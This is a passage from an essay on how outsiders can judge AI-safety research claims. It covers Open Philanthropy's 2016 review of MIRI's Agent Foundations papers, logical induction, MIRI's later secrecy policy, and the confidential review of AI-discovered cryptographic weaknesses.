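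Some of the institute's connections were less impressive than they sounded. In 2011 it told Karnofsky that Google had hired a friend of the community for its "AGI team" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Tallinn quoted the supposed head of that team, Moshe Looks, urging AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply later corrected this, explaining that Google didn't really have an AGI team, although Looks did work on AI there.

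### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had misread the experts' silence. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer account, explains that he had assumed a subject this important must have its own experts, and that they had strong arguments against the institute but weren't bothering to make them. His best guess was that those arguments were about tools and agents.

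After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues didn't necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss the institute's concerns, but mostly took no interest in them or worried about looking unserious. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky thought made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed there was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools, and friends told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

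He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise. He also stopped expecting successful people to judge such questions well, because they were often too busy to think about them carefully.

Karnofsky changed his mind more about the danger than about MIRI's research. He thought MIRI had become better run, and he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into the issues than Bostrom or the relevant people at MIRI. But Open Philanthropy still had "strong reservations" about the research when it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016.

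A commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on the field, made a similar distinction. The commenter said that Karnofsky had been wrong for eight years, but that for about as long MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, which the commenter considered bad strategy. People who warned early about a danger have shown that they can forecast, but they may still be unable to prevent it. A commenter on another forum post, *The AI people have been right a lot*, couldn't name a particular breakthrough in alignment by MIRI in 25 years. This commenter was an outsider and may have missed something, but outsiders are the people who have to rely on reputation.

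### When reputation is good evidence

Past achievements are most informative when they required the same skills as the new claim and outsiders checked them. Perelman's earlier work in geometry met both conditions when he posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Nobody has a comparable record with Friendly AI, since nobody has yet made a superintelligence safe. The closest substitutes are probably smaller problems an author has solved and flaws they correctly predicted in other people's designs. Starting a successful company mostly demonstrates other abilities.

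An endorsement is worth most when the endorser has read the work, knows enough to find a mistake in it and could comfortably have said no. Tallinn had looked for objections and put up his own money, but he hadn't read much of the institute's research.

Reputation is much weaker evidence when a group decides for itself whose opinion counts. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute often seemed to blame disagreement on its critics' inferior rationality, and that it was too selective about whose feedback it took seriously. A group that does this will dismiss outsiders' criticism and accept its own members' praise. If fifty members then call an author brilliant, most of them may be repeating what they heard from the others.

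Outsiders can gradually become insiders too. As Karnofsky came to think better of the effective altruism community, he grew more willing to assume that its arguments were careful. By then he was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, though he thought his changing social circle had influenced him relatively little. Amodei, the sceptic on the 2011 call, also commented on a draft of the 2012 post. Karnofsky has since joined him at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister Daniela. He acknowledged this conflict of interest in a forum post collected under *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*.

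Either man may still be right about AI, but a reader who hears the same opinion from both shouldn't count it as two independent judgements. Karnofsky's change of mind between 2012 and 2015 is better evidence, because he had expected AI researchers to reject Bostrom's book and they didn't. But that was evidence about the danger, and it doesn't support anyone's private design for a Friendly AI. To assess such a design, readers can ask the author's supporters whether they have read it and what mistakes they looked for. If the supporters can only say that the author is brilliant, that may justify reading the design when it becomes public, but it hardly shows that the design would work.

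## A funder's private review of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked a dozen researchers to assess MIRI's mathematics. Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, had earlier judged MIRI mainly by its record and supporters, but MIRI now had technical papers that experts could check. This was a commissioned review, arranged to inform the funder's own decision, and Open Philanthropy chose the readers and wrote the questions. It later published many of the reports, and MIRI published its replies, so outsiders can see far more of this review than of most journal reviews.

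### Who read what

MIRI was working mainly on Agent Foundations, a programme that uses mathematics to study how an ideal machine would reason and make decisions. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. These were not simply MIRI's five best results, because Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff, to find out what additional researchers might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have helped with.

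Three of the five results were in finished papers. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* is about software that checks proofs about software much like itself (HOL is a formal logic for computer-checked proofs). *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* are about logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that someone could work out but hasn't yet. *Optimal Predictors*, on the same subject, was an unfinished draft. Nobody had written up the fifth result, logical induction.

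Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers on AI: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. It also commissioned reports from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Each paper got two of these outside reports, except the one on HOL, which got one because so few people had the right background. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after hearing it presented. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

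Some of the reviewers already had opinions about MIRI. In a 2013 conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Karnofsky said he often talked with Amodei and Steinhardt about how bad MIRI's strategy seemed. Christiano and Dewey, by contrast, had both worked with MIRI.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the questions in an email that appears in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time. The outsiders would say whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning under limited computation. The advisers would say how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own programme, and how helpful more work of this kind would be in addressing AI risk. Open Philanthropy could then judge the quality of the mathematics separately from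 its value for AI safety.

### A digit of pi that nobody has calculated

Standard probability theory doesn't allow us to say that the 10^100th decimal digit of pi has about a one in ten chance of being a 7, although most people would. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*, using an earlier digit. Whether the digit is a 7 follows from the rules of arithmetic, and the theory requires anyone who is certain of a statement to be equally certain of everything that follows from it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to answer 0 or 1, even without doing the calculation.

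At a minimum, a sensible replacement should detect that each digit turns up about a tenth of the time and give 7 a probability of about 10%. It should also be logically consistent, so that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

*Inductive Coherence* describes a program that learns to respect logic by revising its probabilities as it gets more time to compute. If two claims can't both be true, the program learns to give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even before it has determined whether either is true. *Asymptotic Convergence* deals with learning from frequencies when some answers arrive only after very long delays.

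Neither program is practical. One outside reviewer pointed out that the running time in *Inductive Coherence* is doubly exponential. A program that needs 2^(2^n) steps takes about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and more than 10^308 when n is 10. Soares replied that MIRI was looking for a theory of ideal reasoning, and that earlier theories had described methods that no computer could carry out.

### What the reviewers thought of the mathematics

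Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reports by outside reviewers and four by advisers. Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers how long someone else would take to do comparable work, and the advisers how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safe AI.

| Paper | Outsiders on how hard it would be to match | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
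|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would probably need less than a year | One said "fairly typical", the other "less promising than usual" |
| *Inductive Coherence* | One gave no answer and the other couldn't judge | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | One said a couple of weeks for an expert, the other a day or two for a good graduate student | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

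The HOL paper did best. A self-updating program might need to check that its next version is safe, and that version would have to check the one after it. Gödel's theorems prevent a formal system of this kind from proving its own consistency, so each extra layer of checking requires a slightly stronger assumption. The paper presents a tool that supports as many layers as the user is willing to make assumptions for. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet tried it on a real self-updating program.

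The reports on *Asymptotic Convergence* were much harsher. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on, but suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. MIRI posted clarifications, and Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". The other outside reviewer complained of general hand-waving, but the adviser thought the technical quality was reasonable.

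The outsiders also disagreed about whether the work was new. One reviewer believed that nobody else had studied unbounded delays, while the second cited a 2013 paper with a theorem that covers them. Anyone can settle this by reading that paper. The second reviewer also asked why the authors hadn't used a simpler standard method, and Soares replied that their paper contained an example where that method fails.

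Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the HOL paper and the draft, which got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy's impression from the advisers' discussion was that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

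The reviewers' estimates of difficulty, at least, were about right. Soares later said in a forum discussion that MIRI had finished the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* in less than a week, which falls between the two outsiders' estimates. Specialists can estimate this because they have seen many proofs and know roughly how long similar ones take.

### Whether the work would make AI safer

The advisers had much less evidence for judging the work's relevance. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, the leading AI systems use deep learning, so this condition looks much more likely to hold than it did in 2016.

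But whether the condition would hold depended on how technology developed, and no expert in logic or learning theory could settle that by reading the papers. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisers. He may have understood MIRI's work better than the others, or he may have spent so long among people who believed in it that he shared their blind spots.

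Experts could still check, without making a forecast, whether a theorem supported the argument for its usefulness. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* observed that an AI without the property could be perfectly safe if it was suitably unsure of itself. One that had the property could still be dangerously overconfident when it had to act, because the theorem guarantees only that the program will eventually correct itself. The theorem therefore didn't show that a system was safe, although it might help someone develop a theory that did.

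### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. After the review it gave $500,000, despite strong reservations, and said one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Several of the funder's reasons for a grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right values in detail as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. A grant might bring more people and a wider range of ideas into the field, and MIRI had started a second programme closer to ordinary machine learning. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review and deserved something for it.

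Open Philanthropy also knew that its technical judgement might be wrong. MIRI's work was unlikely to attract much money from traditional sources, so if the reviewers had underrated it, there might be few other funders to correct the mistake.

The published doubts may have cost MIRI some donations. With four days left in a fundraiser later that year, MIRI had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was 35% to 60% of what past campaigns had led MIRI to expect, but he could only guess why donors were holding back.

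### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict their outcomes. Soares put the chance that an outside reviewer would call the work "good" at 20% for *Inductive Coherence*, 8% for *Asymptotic Convergence*, 25% for *Optimal Predictors* and 10% for the HOL paper. He most often expected a "meh". These figures imply about 0.7 favourable reports among the five that Open Philanthropy published, and one, on the HOL paper, was clearly favourable. Soares also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws, but the gaps in the *Asymptotic Convergence* proof count against that prediction.

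Soares made these predictions in advance, so they are more convincing than an excuse made afterwards. Suppose a valuable paper of this kind has an 8% chance of a good report, as Soares thought, and a worthless one has a 2% chance (an invented figure). An unfavourable report then lowers the odds that the paper is valuable by only about 6%. But a reader who accepts this loses a way of finding out that MIRI is wrong. A group that expects experts to dislike its work should name another test it expects to pass.

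Soares suggested a better test, a paper MIRI had also offered on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns how agents can learn to predict other agents as capable as themselves. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good report. The paper had passed review at an established AI conference, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet the other criteria for its own review.

Soares's main complaint was that the two weakest-looking papers made sense only together. MIRI had found that the obvious ways of respecting logic and of learning from frequencies were incompatible, and it had counted the two papers as a single result. Open Philanthropy had them reviewed separately. Soares called this an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn that these papers were poor evidence about MIRI's technical work, whoever reviewed them. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff took him to be doubting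 only the outside reports, and they gave the advisers' reports considerable weight.

Yudkowsky raised a more general objection before the review. He wrote that a technique people could actually use in a safe AI would probably have a simple core that took about three paragraphs to explain, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think it was obvious. He thought difficult proofs mostly appeared where MIRI was still confused. This is a fair warning against treating difficulty as a measure of value. But many obvious-looking ideas are worthless, and a funder can't use his argument to tell them from the good ones.

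### The argument in the comments

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the review that winter. One donor found the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He said he would be ecstatic if he told a bright student to work on AI safety and came back a year or more later to find what MIRI had done. He cared less about how hard the theorems were than about whether MIRI was building a useful theory.

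One of Open Philanthropy's advisers answered that the reviewers cared about this too. The adviser quoted an outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence*, who asked why its particular mathematical properties were the right ones and whether they would help anyone making a decision in limited time. The adviser thought nobody could judge a definition without looking at what people can prove with it. The donor conceded that he hadn't quite done his homework. He still thought MIRI might have a valuable theory that it explained badly, while the reviewers suspected that if MIRI couldn't explain the theory's value, it might not have much.

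A harsher critic said that blaming the result on misunderstanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group", and asked who would be convinced if Dewey wasn't after 100 hours. Soares accepted much of the blame. Halfway through, Dewey had written down what he thought MIRI believed, and his account contained many misunderstandings that Soares could have caught earlier by asking him to explain the ideas back. These misunderstandings make Dewey's doubts somewhat weaker evidence against the research, but they also show that a stranger with only the papers would have had little chance of following MIRI's reasoning.

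The critic bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable.

### Logical induction

MIRI released *Logical Induction* in September 2016. The method treats every mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A theorem-prover slowly reveals which statements are true. The prices pass the paper's test if no trader who uses a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

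Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for shares in "this digit of pi is a 7". A trader could sell one for each new digit and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, making an average profit of 10 cents a share forever. The test rules this out, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. Traders can exploit logical mistakes in a similar way, so prices come to reflect logic as well as frequencies.

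*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. Its authors designed the method to have only two of them, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it, and proved that the other ten follow. In the 2016 paper, the authors call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

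According to MIRI, Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to solve the conflict between the two kinds of good reasoning in the reviewed papers. This allows a rough test of how well the reviewers predicted where the work would lead. One outsider had written that *Asymptotic Convergence* would not lead to significant future work, and another that it would take much more work to find out whether it would. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* did better, and though not optimistic, thought that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling the two ideas was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself and could lead somewhere. It seems easier to judge how hard a proof was than where it might lead.

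The result has kept its reputation among people who study the subject. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends it to mathematicians as one answer to how an AI agent might estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before anyone has a proof. This is good evidence that logical induction is important mathematics, but weaker evidence about safety, because the result concerns what an ideal reasoner would believe, not whether the reasoner wants what people want.

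### Dewey's odds

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He considered the part of MIRI's work known as "highly reliable agent design", which aims at a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. After many conversations with MIRI, he thought the best case for it ran as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to correct some systems once they become capable enough.
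2. Designers who don't have a satisfactory account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.

The safest course is therefore to work out such an account first. Soares mostly accepted this summary, but compared the dangerous mistakes to an early decision about how the programming language C stores text, which still causes security holes decades later. He expected most serious flaws to result in a system that didn't work, or one that its designers could see was unsafe but didn't know how to fix, rather than in catastrophe.

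Dewey agreed that the stakes were high and that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he knew of no case where researchers had used a complete theory of reasoning to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. If MIRI's approach matured and little other alignment research took place, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

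He also took the lack of interest among AI researchers as evidence against the approach. The reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of the work, so he doubted they were simply prejudiced. But he admitted that this kind of evidence can mislead. MIRI's work on decision theory had few supporters among philosophers, yet the handful he knew who had studied it seriously had convinced him it was an advance.

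A 10% chance is far too low to rely on the approach, but high enough to justify some funding, and it isn't a Pascal's mugging. Dewey wanted MIRI's research to continue at about its existing size, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it. He was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The larger grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the previous grant. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the grant was meant to cover about half the budget, on condition that MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. The critic on the forum lost the bet, and the $1,000 went to MIRI.

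The increase was mainly due to one very positive review of logical induction, written by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was nearly as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Asking several people makes it more likely that one will be enthusiastic, so the review deserves less weight than it would have had as the first opinion. But it covered a new and better result that none of the outsiders in 2016 had seen.

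After hearing from its advisers, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, of the research's value, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. These were sensible reasons for a funder to give more, but an outsider can't use them to judge the mathematics.

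Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years and said it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before. By then MIRI was keeping much of its new research private, so outside experts could not assess that work as they had assessed the papers in 2016.

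## Research kept secret

The 2016 reviewers could criticise MIRI's mathematics because MIRI had written it up. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private, partly because good alignment research might help somebody build a dangerous AI. If that fear is justified, a careful author could leave a workable approach to Friendly AI unpublished. But an author whose approach doesn't work can give the same reason for not publishing, and may believe it.

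### The argument for secrecy

The argument from information hazards is that some sound alignment work should stay private because an insight into aligning AI may also help people build more powerful AI before anyone can make it safe. An author who waits can still publish later, but nobody can take back a publication.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) supports the first premise with two comparisons. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through each calculation, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This doesn't make programs run faster, and publishing it would hardly help a reckless builder. Probability theory is a more worrying case. An engineer can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, but the people who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its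 own insights would resemble, and thought it might take five or ten years to find out where an idea led.

This danger depends on how AI develops. MIRI conceded that its theories were less likely to affect anyone's progress if deep learning was already close to human-level AI. It also said that machine learning researchers had no practical use for results like logical induction, so the risk came from what somebody might eventually build on them. That worry was reasonable in 2018, when MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but it is less persuasive now that deep learning has come so far without MIRI's theories.

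The second premise is correct about publication but understates the harm of waiting. If builders need a safety method by a certain date, an author who releases it a year late can't undo the delay either. MIRI acknowledged that the longer it withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to find it themselves. If they did find it, secrecy would have achieved only a delay and duplicated work.

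The conclusion applies only to sound work, and secrecy makes it harder to find out whether work is sound. The stranger's design discussed earlier had a 1.6% chance of being workable after one favourable review. Publishing it would therefore most likely expose a faulty design to readers who might find the mistake. The author should still keep it secret if releasing a workable design would do more than about 60 times as much harm as exposing a faulty one would do good. A faulty design might also contain an idea that speeds up AI, which strengthens the case for secrecy. But if somebody intends to rely on the design, exposing the fault could prevent a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how publication could do 60 times as much harm as that catastrophe would.

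Secrecy also hides failures, so outsiders who hear only from groups that think they have succeeded will overestimate how often such work succeeds, as readers do when journals prefer positive results. Cryptographers have the same problem with AI companies. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan urged the companies in November 2026 to publish their unsuccessful attacks on encryption, because researchers need to know what has failed to judge how secure a system is.

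An author's statement that a design is too dangerous to publish is very weak evidence that the design would work, because people with hopeless designs can say this as easily as people with good ones. Unless people with good designs say it more often, a design that had a one in a thousand chance of working before the statement has the same chance after it.

A researcher with a private theory can often publish part of the work, such as a precise statement of the problem or a criticism of another design. Yudkowsky's 2003 objection to Hibbard's plan, for example, showed how a design would fail without giving much help to anyone who wanted to build a more capable AI.

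### The work with Marcello Herreshoff

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser said the Singularity Institute wrote papers partly to show outsiders that it could do serious research. He gave an example of what did not show this: "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about". Marcello Herreshoff was a researcher who worked with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the mathematics of self-improving AI. Muehlhauser didn't say what they found.

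The work may have been excellent and may have helped the few people who knew about it, but to everyone else it was worth no more than the word of people who already believed in the institute. Keeping it secret for good also means that nobody will ever check it, whereas an author who promises to publish in five years can at least expect to be embarrassed if the work turns out to be bad.

One LessWrong commenter worried that secrecy would end the institute's funding and wrote a mock interview with a prospective donor, in which the institute explains that it is training high-school students because it couldn't find any researchers it could trust. The interview was a joke, but an organisation that has to trust everyone who sees its work does have fewer potential colleagues and critics.

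Some of the pair's research did come out in 2013, when the institute, by then called MIRI, released a draft of about 20,000 words and announced it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The announcement doesn't connect the draft to the work Muehlhauser had mentioned. The draft concerns an AI that builds a successor with the same goals, which builds another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The obstacle is the one behind the HOL paper in the 2016 review: an AI that acts only on what it can prove can't show in general that a successor as strong as itself will prove only true things. In the simplest version of the design, each AI can therefore approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, and eventually no further successor can be approved.

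Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original research, but Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped to refine it substantially at a workshop in November 2012, and a second workshop in April 2013 improved it further. Sharing the work with even a few more people was useful. Anyone can now check the obstacle the draft describes, so the draft is much better evidence of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's ability than the research that is kept secret.

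### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its work would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI kept research private partly because of information hazards, but also because it was in a hurry and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. It compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. The comparison is a little flattering, since people remember Faraday's notebooks because the ideas in them turned out to be right. It also doesn't quite fit secret research, because Maxwell was able to read the notebooks.

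MIRI also thought secrecy helped its researchers think. Some had been avoiding whole areas of the subject because, before telling anyone about an idea there, they would have to work out whether it might help the wrong people. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. This is believable, but it is based on the researchers' own impressions and doesn't show that they were right more often.

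MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder to recruit people, get scientific feedback, help researchers elsewhere and persuade donors that the work was worth supporting. It still predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall.

A LessWrong user defended the policy by saying that MIRI had been cautious even with good results. It had reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, which became its best-known piece of mathematics, so good research can go unpublished for months. The same user said that Soares had solved the original version of the tiling problem without publishing the solution, and that they trusted his word. Soares was probably telling the truth, but an honest person can be mistaken about a proof. In 2016, an outside reviewer found gaps in a MIRI proof that Soares had expected to be free of serious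 flaws.

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the private research but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Its goal was to find a new foundation for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual machine learning methods. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work.

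Soares didn't know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Outsiders could tell even less, because MIRI hadn't described the theory in enough detail for them to look for the fault. Another group could spend three years on the same idea without knowing it had already been tried. And if the theory was sound but MIRI had carried it out badly, nobody else could continue the work.

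One of his reasons for losing hope was that the work had gone too slowly. This counts against the 2018 prediction that secrecy would speed things up, but the same project was never tried in the open, where it might also have failed. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, which many organisations would not have done.

Secrecy also made MIRI's published work less useful as evidence. The work it published in 2020 included Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling agents, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoning when none of your hypotheses is true. Readers could examine both, but MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. A good public paper was therefore weak evidence that the private projects, which took up most of the effort, were also good.

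The expected trouble with donors was milder than it might have been. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, although much of the work it funded was secret. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million that year. In January 2024, MIRI repeated Soares's verdict on the research and said it would now prioritize policy and public communication over technical work.

In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter said that withholding most of its work might be reasonable for an organisation with a few large private donors, but was a poor approach for one asking the public for money. The commenter added that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still list the others and say how many hours the dangerous ones had taken, what type of project they were and whether they were still going.

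A MIRI employee replied that people exaggerated the role of secrecy. The employee said MIRI had adopted the secrecy policy because of the danger, but withheld a full list of projects and costs so that it could try unusual things without justifying each one. Donors who preferred to know in advance what they were paying for should give it less, the employee said.

When asked about failures, the employee named a research push in 2020 and 2021 that was "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates don't quite fit the project that Soares had written off in December 2020, so the employee may have meant a later effort or misremembered. The employee also thought MIRI's private estimates of its chances had been fairly accurate. A list of those estimates and their outcomes would have been good evidence of judgement, and MIRI could have published it without revealing any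 method. Without the list, readers also have to take the accuracy of the estimates on trust.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Companies also keep research secret because rivals can copy their ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would work on safety and capability together, but the announcement didn't describe a method. By April 2025 investors had reportedly valued the company at $32 billion. In an interview that November, Sutskever declined to explain one of his ideas about how machines might learn, because researchers no longer discussed all such ideas freely.

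The founders had announced an aim, which is a much smaller claim than having a solution. The investors' money isn't evidence that they could achieve that aim safely, because investors may profit from a company that makes a powerful AI, or from selling their shares at a higher price, whether or not the company's safety methods would work on a superintelligence.

Commercial secrecy would be most worrying when such a company was ready to switch its product on. MIRI's private theory failed without hurting anyone because MIRI hadn't used it to build a superintelligence. A company with a secret safety method would be relying on it, and the only people able to find any mistake in it might be employees who owned shares. The company could try to publish its argument for safety while keeping its training methods private, but the two may be hard to separate if the first premise of the argument for secrecy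 is right.

### Checking a claim without publishing it

The simplest way to check a private claim is to show it to a few experts who promise not to pass it on. Open Philanthropy did this with logical induction in 2016. Anthropic did it on a larger scale in November 2026, before releasing four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption that designers hope will resist quantum computers. One paper contained a new quantum attack on some of the underlying mathematics.

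The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is an independent panel of 21 cryptographers. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic showed the results to several members two weeks before publication. The panel concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards and would take vastly more computation than known attacks, though it expected somebody to improve the attack soon. Anthropic released the papers the same day as the assessment, so other cryptographers could check both the attack and the panel's opinion of it.

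Even two weeks of confidentiality caused trouble, because people who hear that a secret exists tend to guess at the details. An Anthropic engineer linked to the panel's website the day before the release, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the speculation that followed. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, publicly reassured people that the result didn't affect Bitcoin. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that he later asked why this had been left to "random folks like me".

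The greater weakness of confidential review is that so few people take part. Suppose each expert, working independently, has a 5% chance of noticing a subtle mistake. At least one of three confidential reviewers will find it about 14% of the time, compared with more than 99% for a hundred public readers. Few papers get that many careful readers, but a secret one certainly won't. If the author also picks the reviewers, they may share the author's blind spots. Reviewers can make their verdict more useful by publishing their names, how long they spent, what they saw and what they could not check.

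An author who trusts nobody can still use a cryptographic commitment to prove that a document existed on a certain date. The author adds a long random string to the document and puts the whole text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The author publishes the code somewhere with a reliable date and keeps the full text private. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code, and the random string prevents people from guessing a short document and testing the guess. Changing even a comma would produce a different code, so when the author releases the full text years later, anyone can hash it and compare the codes to check that it is unchanged.

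A commitment establishes a document's date, but the document may still be nonsense. An author could also commit to ten contradictory theories and later reveal only the one that worked, so readers should ask how many commitments there were. Commitments are more useful for predictions. In 2018 MIRI could have committed to a page describing what it expected its private research to achieve by 2020, then revealed it that year. Readers would have learned how far the project had fallen short without seeing how it worked.

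A third possibility is to tell a government. Governments have experts who are used to keeping secrets, and they can act on what they learn. The British AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, already employs people who study alignment. But a government might want to use a dangerous insight itself, and the public would usually hear only a short statement from an official, as happened with a different cryptographic discovery in December 2026.

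### A secret that two governments took seriously

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly told the US government. They didn't name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

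The US National Security Agency had already warned on 2 December that AI companies had made such discoveries. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't name the algorithms and, when asked who had found the weaknesses, referred journalists to the NSA.

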